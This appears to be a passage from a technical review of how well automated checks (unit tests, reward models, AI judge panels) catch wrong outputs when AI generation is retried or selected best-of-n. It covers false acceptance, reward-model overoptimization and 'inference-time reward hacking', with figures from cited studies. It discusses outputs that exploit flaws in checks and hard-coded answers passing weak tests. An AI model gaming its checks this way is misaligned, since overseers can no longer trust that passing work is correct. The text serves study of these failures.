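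In separate runs, the prompts asked for particular naming styles, short lines or comments. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. If that holds more widely, style could help pick out the correct programs among those that pass the tests, as the learned ranking did for Prophet's patches. Stroebl and colleagues didn't test this use of style.

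Across a benchmark, the ceiling on a loop's success rate is its average precision over all tasks. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and the relation was nearly linear across several model families. If a weak model's ceiling is below the share of tasks that a stronger model gets right on its first attempt, the weak model can't catch up however many times it retries. This was true of many of the weaker models when compared with GPT-4o.

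The result weakens the inference that a cheap model with many attempts can replace an expensive one. It doesn't contradict the SWE-bench Lite figures, because those compare pass rates. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the gap between their models if they had used the original tests both as the check and as the standard of correctness. The ceilings of the weakest models are uncertain, because even after 1,000 attempts Command Light had no passing program for a substantial share of the HumanEval tasks.

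### Why late passes are less reliable

Although the reliability of a pass stays constant on any one task, Stroebl and colleagues found that across whole benchmarks the share of wrong programs rose with the number of attempts. They explain that, for many models, most tasks are either very easy or very hard. The model passes the easy ones within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

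They illustrate this with a simple model of two kinds of task, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and each attempt at one has a probability p = 0.87 of producing a correct program. The other 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

On an easy task, an attempt passes with probability 0.87 + 0.25 × 0.13 = 0.9025, and 96% of the passes are correct. On a hard task, it passes with probability 0.13 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.3475, and only 37% of the passes are correct. These percentages are the same on every attempt, but the share of hard tasks grows. About 10% of the easy tasks fail the first attempt, compared with 65% of the hard ones, so hard tasks make up 83% of the tasks that get a second attempt and 97% of those that get a third. As a result, the share of passes that are correct falls from 84%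 on the first attempt to 58% on the second and 42% on the third, then settles at around 37%.

The table adds up the results for different limits on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Pass rate | Correct results | Wrong results | Wrong share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 56% | 11% | 16% |
| 2 | 82% | 64% | 17% | 21% |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21% | 24% |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | 25% | 27% |
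| No limit | 100% | 72% | 28% | 28% |

Every extra attempt still increases the share of correct results, which rises from 56% to 72%. But wrong passes rise by 17 percentage points over the same range, slightly more than the 16-point gain in correct results. Whether retrying is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong pass does compared with the benefit of a correct one.

In the model, the tests catch the same share of wrong programs on hard tasks as on easy ones. Reliability would fall faster if they caught a smaller share on hard tasks, and more slowly if they caught a larger one.

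Since the attempts are independent, selection is enough to explain why reliability falls, but it may not explain why the tests accept so many wrong programs. HumanEval and MBPP are old, public benchmarks, and training on copies of them could have raised the false-acceptance rate before any retrying began. Stroebl and colleagues didn't investigate this.

### How many attempts are worth making

To account for the harm from wrong programs that pass the tests, Stroebl and colleagues gave the loop 1 point for returning a correct program, subtracted C points for returning a wrong one, and gave 0 points if no program passed. They tried values of C from 0 to 8. For each model, they took 200 programs per HumanEval task, shuffled them 1,000 times, and calculated the average score for every limit up to 200 attempts. They did not subtract points for computing time.

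With C = 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models plotted, which were from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When C is high enough, it is best not to use the model at all. GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat because it solves most of these tasks on the first attempt, so retrying helps little.

The two-difficulty example shows where these limits come from. If a pass has a chance q of being correct, its average value is q − C(1 − q), which is positive only if q is greater than C/(1 + C). That threshold is 50% for C = 1, 80% for C = 4 and about 89% for C = 8. In the example, passes on the first, second and third attempts are correct 84%, 58% and 42% of the time, so the loop should stop after two attempts if C = 1 and after one if C = 4, and it shouldn't run at all if C = 8.

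A developer who could tell easy tasks from hard ones would do better than with any single limit on attempts. With C = 4, a pass on an easy task is worth accepting after any number of attempts, because 96% of such passes are correct, but a pass on a hard task is not worth accepting even on the first attempt. A limit on attempts crudely captures some of this benefit, because repeated failures suggest that a task is hard.

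The limit of five attempts is not a general rule. The share of wrong passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so the best limit for those families was much higher, especially when C was low. Stroebl and colleagues say they couldn't find an intuitive reason for the difference, and they don't claim to know the right value of C for any real use. C might be very high for code that handles security, where a wrong pass could open a hole for attackers, and close to zero for a throwaway script.

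The scoring also assigns no penalty for returning nothing. If a person then has to write the program from scratch, it makes sense to accept somewhat less reliable passes to avoid some of that work.

### False acceptance in weak and strong models

Iyengar repeated the analysis in October 2026 and calculated each model's false-acceptance rate. On HumanEval, it ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The 17 models ranked almost the same by this rate as by accuracy, and ten models on MBPP showed the same pattern. Iyengar used the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, so this is a check of their analysis and not independent evidence.

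Iyengar's finding that stronger models' wrong programs pass more often seems to conflict with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that weaker models produce more false positives. Both can be true because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed.

Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 87% of the time. These accuracies are invented, but the false-acceptance rates are measured.

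| Out of 1,000 programs | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 870 |
| Wrong | 900 | 130 |
| False-acceptance rate | 1.5% | 31% |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 40 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 88% | 96% |

The strong model's wrong programs are about 20 times as likely to pass the tests as the weak model's, but its odds of writing a correct program are 60 times as high. A program that passes is therefore more likely to be correct if the strong model wrote it.

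Neither study tests why stronger models' errors get past the tests more often. One likely reason is that a weak model's wrong program often fails to run or solves the wrong problem, which almost any test will catch. A strong model's wrong program is more likely to work on ordinary inputs and fail only on unusual ones that the tests leave out. Another likely reason is that strong models are wrong on fewer tasks, and those tasks may tend to have awkward special cases and poor tests. The averages for the two models would then cover different tasks.

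If a stronger model replaces the one in a retry loop and the tests stay the same, its passes will probably be more reliable on the same tasks. But people often give a stronger model harder work. If the strong model in the table got only 10% of the harder tasks right, and 31% of its wrong programs still passed, 26% of its passes would be correct. Iyengar recommends measuring the check's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

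Iyengar also used a set of maths problems to study 19 reward models, which are AI models that score an answer instead of passing or failing it. For 16 of the 19, wrong answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed score threshold more often than wrong answers from a smaller one. The difference disappeared after he set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A set of pass-or-fail tests has no such threshold, so the developer has to write better tests instead.

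### Other benchmarks and newer models

CodeContests provides a separate measure of how common wrong passes are, because each problem has some public tests and a larger set that includes hidden ones. Iyengar ran 80,403 of the programs that Brown and colleagues had released from three models, using the public tests as the check and the full set as the standard for correctness. No wrong programs passed the public tests on most problems, but many passed on a few. As on the other benchmarks, the rate of wrong passes was higher for stronger models.

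The loop's main limit on CodeContests was therefore coverage, since none of the three models ever solved most of the problems. With budgets measured in attempts by the smaller Llama model, the success rate rose from 2.9% at four attempts per problem to 15.3% at 256, and was still rising. Iyengar also simulated a loop that stops working on a problem after the first pass and spends the saved attempts on problems still unsolved. This raised the success rate by about half a percentage point on average. With weaker tests it could backfire, because it sends extra attempts to the tasks where passes are least reliable.

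HumanEval tasks are small enough that a careless program can get most inputs right. But a competition problem usually needs a particular algorithm, and a program without it may fail even the simplest examples. This could explain why the public tests work so well on CodeContests, but nobody has tested it directly.

The CodeContests tests used to judge correctness have faults too. Brown and colleagues ran them on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and some failed on 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions. Some problems allow several right answers but have tests that accept only one. Others have tests with inputs that the problem rules out, such as zero where the description specifies a positive number. So some of the programs that Iyengar counted as wrong may be correct, and the actual false-acceptance rate may be even lower than he found.

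Even so, coverage is a poor predictor of a loop's success. Iyengar compared several ways of predicting that success from a small trial. Predictions based on the growth of coverage, which in effect assume a perfect check, were off by 6 to 24 percentage points with real checks.

The ceiling on precision follows from probability alone, so it applies to current models as well as older ones whenever a check accepts some wrong programs. The specific numbers are less likely to apply, because both studies used programs from models released in 2024 or earlier. Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval on the first attempt, so they rarely need retries there. The strengthened tests for SWE-bench Verified show that wrong passes are still common among recent agents on realistic tasks, but they don't measure how reliability changes with retries.

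*Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the newer Qwen3 family of models. In one competition problem, a program has to remove pairs of neighbouring numbers from a list so that the differences within the pairs add up to as much as possible. Two programs passed all the benchmark's tests but gave different answers on a new list of seven numbers. One answered 159, which is achievable. The other answered 167 because it ignored the rule that numbers must be neighbours when they are removed. Ma and colleagues don't report how often this happens.

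They do provide evidence on what happens when an AI model writes the tests, a question Stroebl and colleagues left open. This is closer to normal use, where nobody has prepared trusted tests in advance. In CodeRM, one method they tried, a model writes tests with expected answers, and the system uses the results to pick one of several candidate programs. With the larger of two Qwen3 models, going from 8 candidates to 64 lowered the success rate on three of five benchmarks, by about one percentage point each, and raised it slightly on the other two. The smaller model's results were also mixed. Writing the expected answer to a hard problem can be as difficult as solving it, so the tests may contain the same kinds of error as the programs.

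Another method works without expected answers. It runs all the candidates on the same inputs, groups those that give the same output on each input, and picks the program that is most often in the largest group. Random inputs are often too ordinary to separate right programs from wrong ones, so Ma and colleagues trained a model to search for inputs on which two candidates disagree. On OJBench, a set of difficult competition problems, a single program by the larger Qwen3 model was correct 37.1% of the time. Choosing among 64 programs raised this to 39.5% with CodeRM, 44.2% with random inputs and 48.6% with the trained model's inputs. Going from 8 candidates to 64 improved the trained model's results on all five benchmarks. However, the method will pick a wrong program if most of the candidates make the same mistake. Programs counted as correct if they passed the benchmark's own tests, which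 wrong programs can also pass.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of a recent benchmark for coding agents. The audit found 28 faults in the benchmark's checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. They may have missed other faults that accepted wrong work, because a surprising failure gives people a reason to inspect the check and a pass usually doesn't.

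In one of the two cases, a task was meant to test whether an agent could write a program that solves the equations of fluid flow, but its check didn't require a real solver. The three strongest models wrote real solvers anyway, between 477 and 1,560 lines long, and none hard-coded the value being checked, so the weakness did no harm. It could still do harm in a retry loop, because hard-coded answers, even if rare, would be more common among the programs that passed than among all the programs generated.

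## Choosing the best of many answers with a reward model

Unit tests work when a program can check the output. Nobody can write such a test for whether an explanation is clear or a summary is fair, so developers often train a reward model to score the answers instead. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model until the preferred answer tends to get the higher score. Only the differences between scores carry information. Adding ten to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so no particular score counts as a pass.

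Developers tend to use reward models for best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n independent answers. The standard rises with n, because the winner has to beat n − 1 other answers, whereas a pass-or-fail loop holds every attempt to the same standard. The chance that the winner's score is in the top 1% for that generator and prompt is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 1% for one answer, 47% for 64 answers and more than 99.9% for 1,000.

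Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of a model's answers get a low score, and 10% of those are correct. Another 29% get a high score, and 60% of those are correct. The last 1% get a very high score, but only 20% of them are correct, because the reward model overrates long, elaborate answers.

| Answers generated (n) | Winner has a very high score | Winner is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 25% |
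| 4 | 4% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 20% |

Accuracy more than doubles by n = 10, then falls until the top-scoring answer is less likely to be correct than one picked at random. If a loop instead accepted the first answer with a high or very high score, that answer would be correct 59% of the time, no matter how many attempts it took.

Iyengar proves the general result that, as n grows, the accuracy of best-of-n converges to the precision at the very top of the score range, which is 20% here. The average reliability of high scores stops mattering. The earlier limit on how common a flaw can become also loosens with every extra answer, because a flaw can be at most n times as common among winners as among raw answers. A flaw found in one answer in 10,000 that always gets the top score would appear in 9.5% of winners at n = 1,000.

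### Why the winner's score is too high

A reward model can overstate the quality of the winning answer even if it has no systematic flaw. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, because it is usually one with a large positive error. Someone who picks that option therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The gap grows with more options, to 1.5 for ten, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

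The disappointment is smaller when some options really are better, since a good option can win without a lucky error. But it shrinks less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed a simulation mistake, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options with true values one unit apart. The best option wins 73% of the time in that case.

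The optimizer's curse doesn't by itself make a larger n harmful. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both are normally distributed. On average, the fraction of a high score that reflects real quality is

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the winner's score advantage reflects real quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scores about 4.6 above average but is really about 2.3 above. The highest-scoring of ten scores about 2.2 above average but is really about 1.1 above. The winner at n = 1,000 is therefore better than the winner at n = 10, although its score overstates its quality by more.

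Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment, which moves each estimate towards the value that seemed likely beforehand. Here that would mean halving every score's distance from the average. The winner's score would then be accurate, but the ranking would stay the same, so best-of-n would return the same answer. An adjustment changes the choice only if it lowers some scores more than others, for instance by taking more off the scores of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge.

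### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring how true quality changes as n grows takes a huge number of human judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality of each answer. This model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they ran best-of-n with each proxy and checked the gold scores of the answers it chose.

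As n increased, the winners' proxy scores kept rising, while their gold scores rose at first and then fell, a decline researchers call *overoptimization*. The generator was the same at every n and received no feedback, so selection alone caused the fall.

Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against the KL divergence, a measure of how far selection moves the distribution of answers away from the generator's own. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

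KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

using natural logarithms. To see why, let u be the fraction of the generator's answers that score lower than a given one. For a raw answer, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For a winner, u has density n × u^(n−1), because all n − 1 other answers have to score lower. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density among winners. That is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, which is −1/n.

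With d for the square root of KL, the curve that fitted the gold scores was

gold score = d(a − bd),

where the gold score of a single random answer counts as zero, and a and b are positive constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. At n = 1,000, KL is about 5.9 and d is about 2.4. At n = 60,000, KL is 10 and d is still only 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it with an experiment that went up to 60,000, where its predictions held up well.

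Because d grows so slowly with n, even a choice of n that is quite far from the best one loses little of the gain. If a proxy's curve peaks at n = 1,000, the formula gives 74% of the maximum gain at n = 10, 95% at n = 100 and 97% at n = 10,000. The gain would not fall to zero until around 50 billion answers. So on curves of this shape, generating too many answers mostly wastes computing power.

Larger proxies reached higher peaks, and a and b changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference.

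The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, since its answers were better to begin with. But both generators' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. With unit tests, by contrast, stronger models' wrong programs were more likely to pass. Two generators are too few to show that reward models differ from tests in this way.

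Gao and colleagues also trained generators by reinforcement learning to get high proxy scores. Gold scores again rose and then fell, but at much larger KL distances, so the same KL distance doesn't mean the same amount of optimization in both methods.

The gold and proxy models share the GPT-3 architecture, so they may make similar mistakes. An answer that exploits a flaw in both would get a high gold score, even though a person might judge it to be bad. Human ratings could therefore start to fall earlier than gold scores, or fall more steeply.

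Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied the effect of training data more closely. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold score it reached. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%, so the benefit of extra data diminishes quickly. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted the results almost as well as √(log M), while M and √M fitted much worse. The pattern persisted when simulated noise reversed a third of the labels.

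More data should also move the peak to a larger n. Aouad and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In this case, the KL divergence that the data can support grows in proportion to log M. The KL of best-of-n is close to log n − 1 for large n, so n can grow as a power of M. Their bounds put this power between a half and one. By that reckoning, a hundred times as many comparisons would justify generating between ten and a hundred times as many answers.

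### When more answers make the choice worse

Normally distributed noise that affects all answers equally reduces the gain from selection but can't turn it into a loss, so Gao and colleagues point out that the fall they measured must have another cause.

One way to look for such a fault is to plot the average true quality of answers against their score rank, from lowest to highest. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, call this a calibration curve and prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if the curve turns down somewhere. Where it turns down determines the n at which the decline appears, because the result at a given n depends mostly on the top 1/n of answers. In the invented example, the curve turns down in the top 1%, so the damage is small at n = 10 and dominates at n = 100. No ordinary test would reveal a fault confined to one answer in a million.

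Developers usually grade reward models by how often they rank a pair of answers correctly. This measure averages over all answers, including the many that best-of-n will never select. One of the reward models that Gui and colleagues simulated ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but its choices still got worse at large n. Pooling scores from different tasks can also make a reward model look better than it is. When Iyengar examined one used on SWE-bench Verified, the chance that a correct patch outscored a wrong one was 79% with all tasks pooled and 75% within a single task. The pooled figure was higher because the model gave higher scores on easier tasks, which doesn't help it choose between patches for the same task.

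Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for best-of-n and similar methods. But their main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", shows only that true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. That allows four outcomes: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and decline from the start. A reward model that ranks every answer correctly gives steady improvement, so a fall is not inevitable for every reward model.

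The limit of one turn seems to need an extra condition. Gui and colleagues show that the results of best-of-n can turn as many times as the calibration curve does. Suppose that, in the invented example, one answer in 100,000 scores even higher than the rest and is always correct. Accuracy would then rise to 55%, fall to 21% at n = 1,000 and climb to nearly 100% by n = 1,000,000. If the calibration curve has a single peak, a developer can stop at the first decline and know that a larger n won't do better.

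#### Large errors and extreme scores

Whether the curve turns down depends on how common very large scoring errors are. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus an error, and the error doesn't depend on the answer. An answer with a score of 10 might have a quality of 1 and an error of 9, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. The table shows how much more likely the smaller error is than the larger one under three error distributions. The higher this ratio, the stronger the evidence that the answer has a quality of 1 rather than 0.

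| Distribution of errors | Score of 5 | Score of 10 | Effect of increasing n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90 times | 13,000 times | Quality keeps improving |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Quality levels off |
| Student's t (heavy tails) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times | Quality eventually falls back to average |

When errors are normally distributed, a slightly larger error is much rarer, so an extreme score is strong evidence of quality. When errors have heavy tails, an error of 10 is nearly as common as an error of 9, so the evidence gets weaker as the score gets higher. The ratios in the table assume a standard normal distribution, a Laplace distribution with scale 1 and a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Gui and colleagues prove the effects in the last column for any true quality that has an upper and lower limit.

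In their simulations up to n = 512, quality clearly declined when the errors had the heaviest tails. When the tails were only slightly heavy, quality was still rising at n = 512, even though in theory it must eventually fall. So a curve that rises throughout a test doesn't guarantee that quality will keep rising at larger n.

Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. This seems plausible for language models, because there are many more ways for an answer to be wrong than right. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) study tasks where each answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds on these tasks if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one.

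Suppose both groups have normally distributed scores, and correct answers score higher on average. If the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, the best wrong answer will eventually overtake the best correct one. Accuracy rises at first because of the difference in averages and then falls towards zero because of the difference in spread. The two top scores become about equal when n is

exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

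With means one unit apart and standard deviations of 1.0 for correct answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, the formula gives about 260 answers. Changing the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 gives seven, and changing it to 1.2 gives almost 270,000. Small errors in measuring the spread can therefore change the recommended n enormously. Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a rough guide to where the decline takes over, not the exact best value of n.

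### How often the decline happens

Gui and colleagues examined how common such declines are with real reward models. They tested 13 reward models on a public set of 32 answers per prompt, covering five types of task: maths, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and Python programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task type, answers in the top eighth of scores were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on the programming tasks, which came from MBPP+.

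With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, picking the highest-scoring program was worse than picking one at random. At n = 32, accuracy had dropped by 17.1 points with InternLM2-7B, 16.5 with Starling-7B and 7.6 even with Nemotron-340B, which has 340 billion parameters.

With only 32 answers per prompt, the test could easily miss faults in the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues ran a second test with 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems and found no clear decline in accuracy when reward models saw the problem and the answer together. When Tulu-3 8B scored answers without seeing the problem, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was six points lower by n = 256. Replacing the problem with a placeholder, while keeping the usual conversation layout, removed the clear decline. So the missing problem can't fully explain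 the decline, and the change of format may have caused it.

*Best-of-n* selection can also control a robot. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot controlled by an AI model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. At intervals during a task, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and a scoring rule rated each predicted result, giving equal weight to safety and progress. The robot then carried out the sequence with the highest score.

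The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator that scored the candidates, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects. With these errors, going from one candidate to 75 still helped on average, raising the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowering the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate simulator, 75 candidates gave 49.8% and 4.5%, so the errors removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations.

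On some tasks, though, the robot did worse with more candidates. When it had to hand over a can of soda, its completion rate fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues picked this task because it showed the effect, and each percentage comes from ten runs, so the results show that such drops can happen but not how common they are.

A comparison that kept the situations and candidates the same provides better evidence. The researchers saved all 75 candidates at each decision, then applied a stricter rule to either the first five or the whole set. The rule discarded every candidate with a predicted safety violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. It picked an unsafe action in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 with 75, and every one of these actions had passed the safety check. A larger set is more likely to contain an action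 that has high predicted progress and is wrongly marked as safe, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove it.

### Limits on n, softer selection and penalties for unfamiliar answers

The most direct remedy is to generate fewer answers. Gui and colleagues tested this by splitting the data for each task in half. If the top scores in one half looked unreliable, they used that half to choose a limit on n and then measured the effect on the other half. The procedure raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points across the six with unreliable top scores, compared with always using 32 answers.

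This requires a sample of answers already marked as right or wrong, for the same kind of task, generator and reward model. A limit also can't fix a bad ranking. For the three reward models whose choices were worse than random, the best setting is n = 1, which means not using the reward model at all. How often the reward model ranks pairs correctly takes less work to measure, and it predicted where a limit would help about as well as the analysis of top scores did, but it doesn't show what the limit should be.

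Yano and colleagues propose a way to set the limit without marked answers. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores alone, assume that the group with the higher average contains the correct answers, and then apply the formula for when wrong answers catch up. If the reward model gives wrong answers higher scores on average, though, the method will treat them as the correct ones, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores.

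*Soft best-of-n* picks one of the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. With a moderate λ, the system doesn't always return an overrated answer that scores highest, but it also sometimes passes over an answer whose high score is deserved.

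Khattar and colleagues tried four values of this setting on the robot tasks with 75 candidates. When the scoring simulator had the arm respond too weakly to commands, the best value raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%. When the arm responded too strongly, a different value raised it from 47.8% to 52.2%. With noisy object positions, it rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The softest setting lost most of the benefit of selection. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because choosing the best of four settings by their measured results is itself subject to the optimizer's curse. Each result comes from 600 runs, so a difference of four points isn't much larger than chance variation would produce.

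They also tried changing the weights on safety and progress. On the hardest human-safety cases from one group of 15 tasks, new weights combined with soft selection gave 43 safe completions out of 50, compared with 34 for the original weights. Across all the held-out test tasks, however, the new weights helped slightly under one kind of simulator error and made both safety and completion worse under another.

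Khalaf and colleagues propose a simpler version of soft selection called *Best-of-Poisson*. It runs ordinary best-of-n but draws n at random each time from a Poisson distribution, so the developer sets only the average. At a given KL distance, its proxy score is very close to the theoretical maximum. A high proxy score doesn't guarantee high true quality, so the developer still has to decide how far to raise the average. Khalaf and colleagues also provide *HedgeTune*, which finds the setting with the highest true quality. Like the limits on n, the algorithm needs a set of answers with known true scores.

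In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) try to separate deserved high scores from undeserved ones, which neither a smaller n nor a softer choice does. They lower the scores of unfamiliar answers, on the theory that reward models make their worst errors on answers unlike those they learned from. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. Its predictions tend to be poor for unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from each score. Because this penalty varies between answers, it can change which one wins.

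They tested the method, which they call *caution*, on a small Llama model's answers to three sets of reasoning problems. The small network had learned only from answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the peak accuracy and, after the arrow, the accuracy at n = 512.

| Basis for choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
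| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward model with the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the other two sets, the combination did worse than ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer, so using the reward model's score made the selection worse. The fall on BigBench-Hard, from 17.3% to 1.7%, is far steeper than the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

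On one GSM8K problem, the penalty moved a wrong answer from first to 996th place among 1,000 answers. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts. The correct answer is 100. The answer that the reward model alone ranked first was a long, numbered solution that halved the wrong quantity and arrived at 50. It also didn't follow the instructed format for the final number, so the penalty may have worked partly by detecting the wrong format. If so, some of the improvement could disappear on tasks without a fixed format.

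Penalising unfamiliar answers can also exclude good ones. These tests can't show this well, because routine methods solve most school maths problems. An earlier method kept the whole selection close to the generator's usual output, and Yu and colleagues criticise it for rejecting answers that were unusual but better. Their own penalty is narrower, but it can have the same effect, since an original solution and a misleading one may both look unlike the training examples.

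## Answers and plans repaired until an AI judge accepts them

A reward model returns a score without an explanation. Many developers instead prompt a general-purpose language model to act as a judge, which accepts or rejects an answer and can explain what it finds wrong. The system can then give this criticism to the generator as instructions for the next attempt. AI judges also make mistakes, so developers often ask several of them and take a majority vote.

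### Asking more judges

Iyengar tested voting using the recorded verdicts of eight AI judges on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The questions came from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each vote, Iyengar picked one of the judges at random.

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Using nine votes instead of one changed the share of problems with a correct final answer by no more than 0.3 percentage points. On GPQA, the extra votes added 1.2 points with 4 answers per question, 3.3 points with 16, and 4.8 points with 64.

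A majority vote among judges filters out errors that few of them make, but it makes errors that most of them make more likely to get through. If four in five judges would accept a particular wrong answer, a majority of nine judges drawn independently accepts it 98% of the time. If only one in ten would, the majority accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

Voting also helps correct answers that most judges recognise, so a higher false-acceptance rate doesn't by itself make voting harmful. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, where t is the acceptance rate for correct answers and f is the rate for wrong ones, so voting lowers precision exactly when it lowers t/f. On MATH-500, nine votes raised f from 50.7% to 53.4% and t from 93.1% to 95.5%, so t/f fell from 1.84 to 1.79. On GPQA, f fell by a quarter and t rose by 7%, which increased t/f by a factor of about 1.4. The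 effect varied within each benchmark, with voting lowering precision on 61% of the MATH-500 problems and raising it on 86% of the GPQA questions.

A judge can also do harm by rejecting good work. Iyengar studied a coding agent that solved 32.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each. When the system submitted only patches that an AI judge rated at least 50% likely to be right, the share fell to 25.1%. The judge had rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches, and there was no second attempt to replace them. This score treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so the filter might still be worthwhile where a wrong patch does more harm than no patch. Iyengar's planning method did not use the judge for a single attempt, and it set a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

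### What a panel of judges is worth

If judges erred independently, a panel of nine would be far more accurate than any of its members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far real judges fall short of this. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct label.

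To express the overlap between judges as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel is worth 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, so no number of judges with this correlation would be worth more than 2.6.

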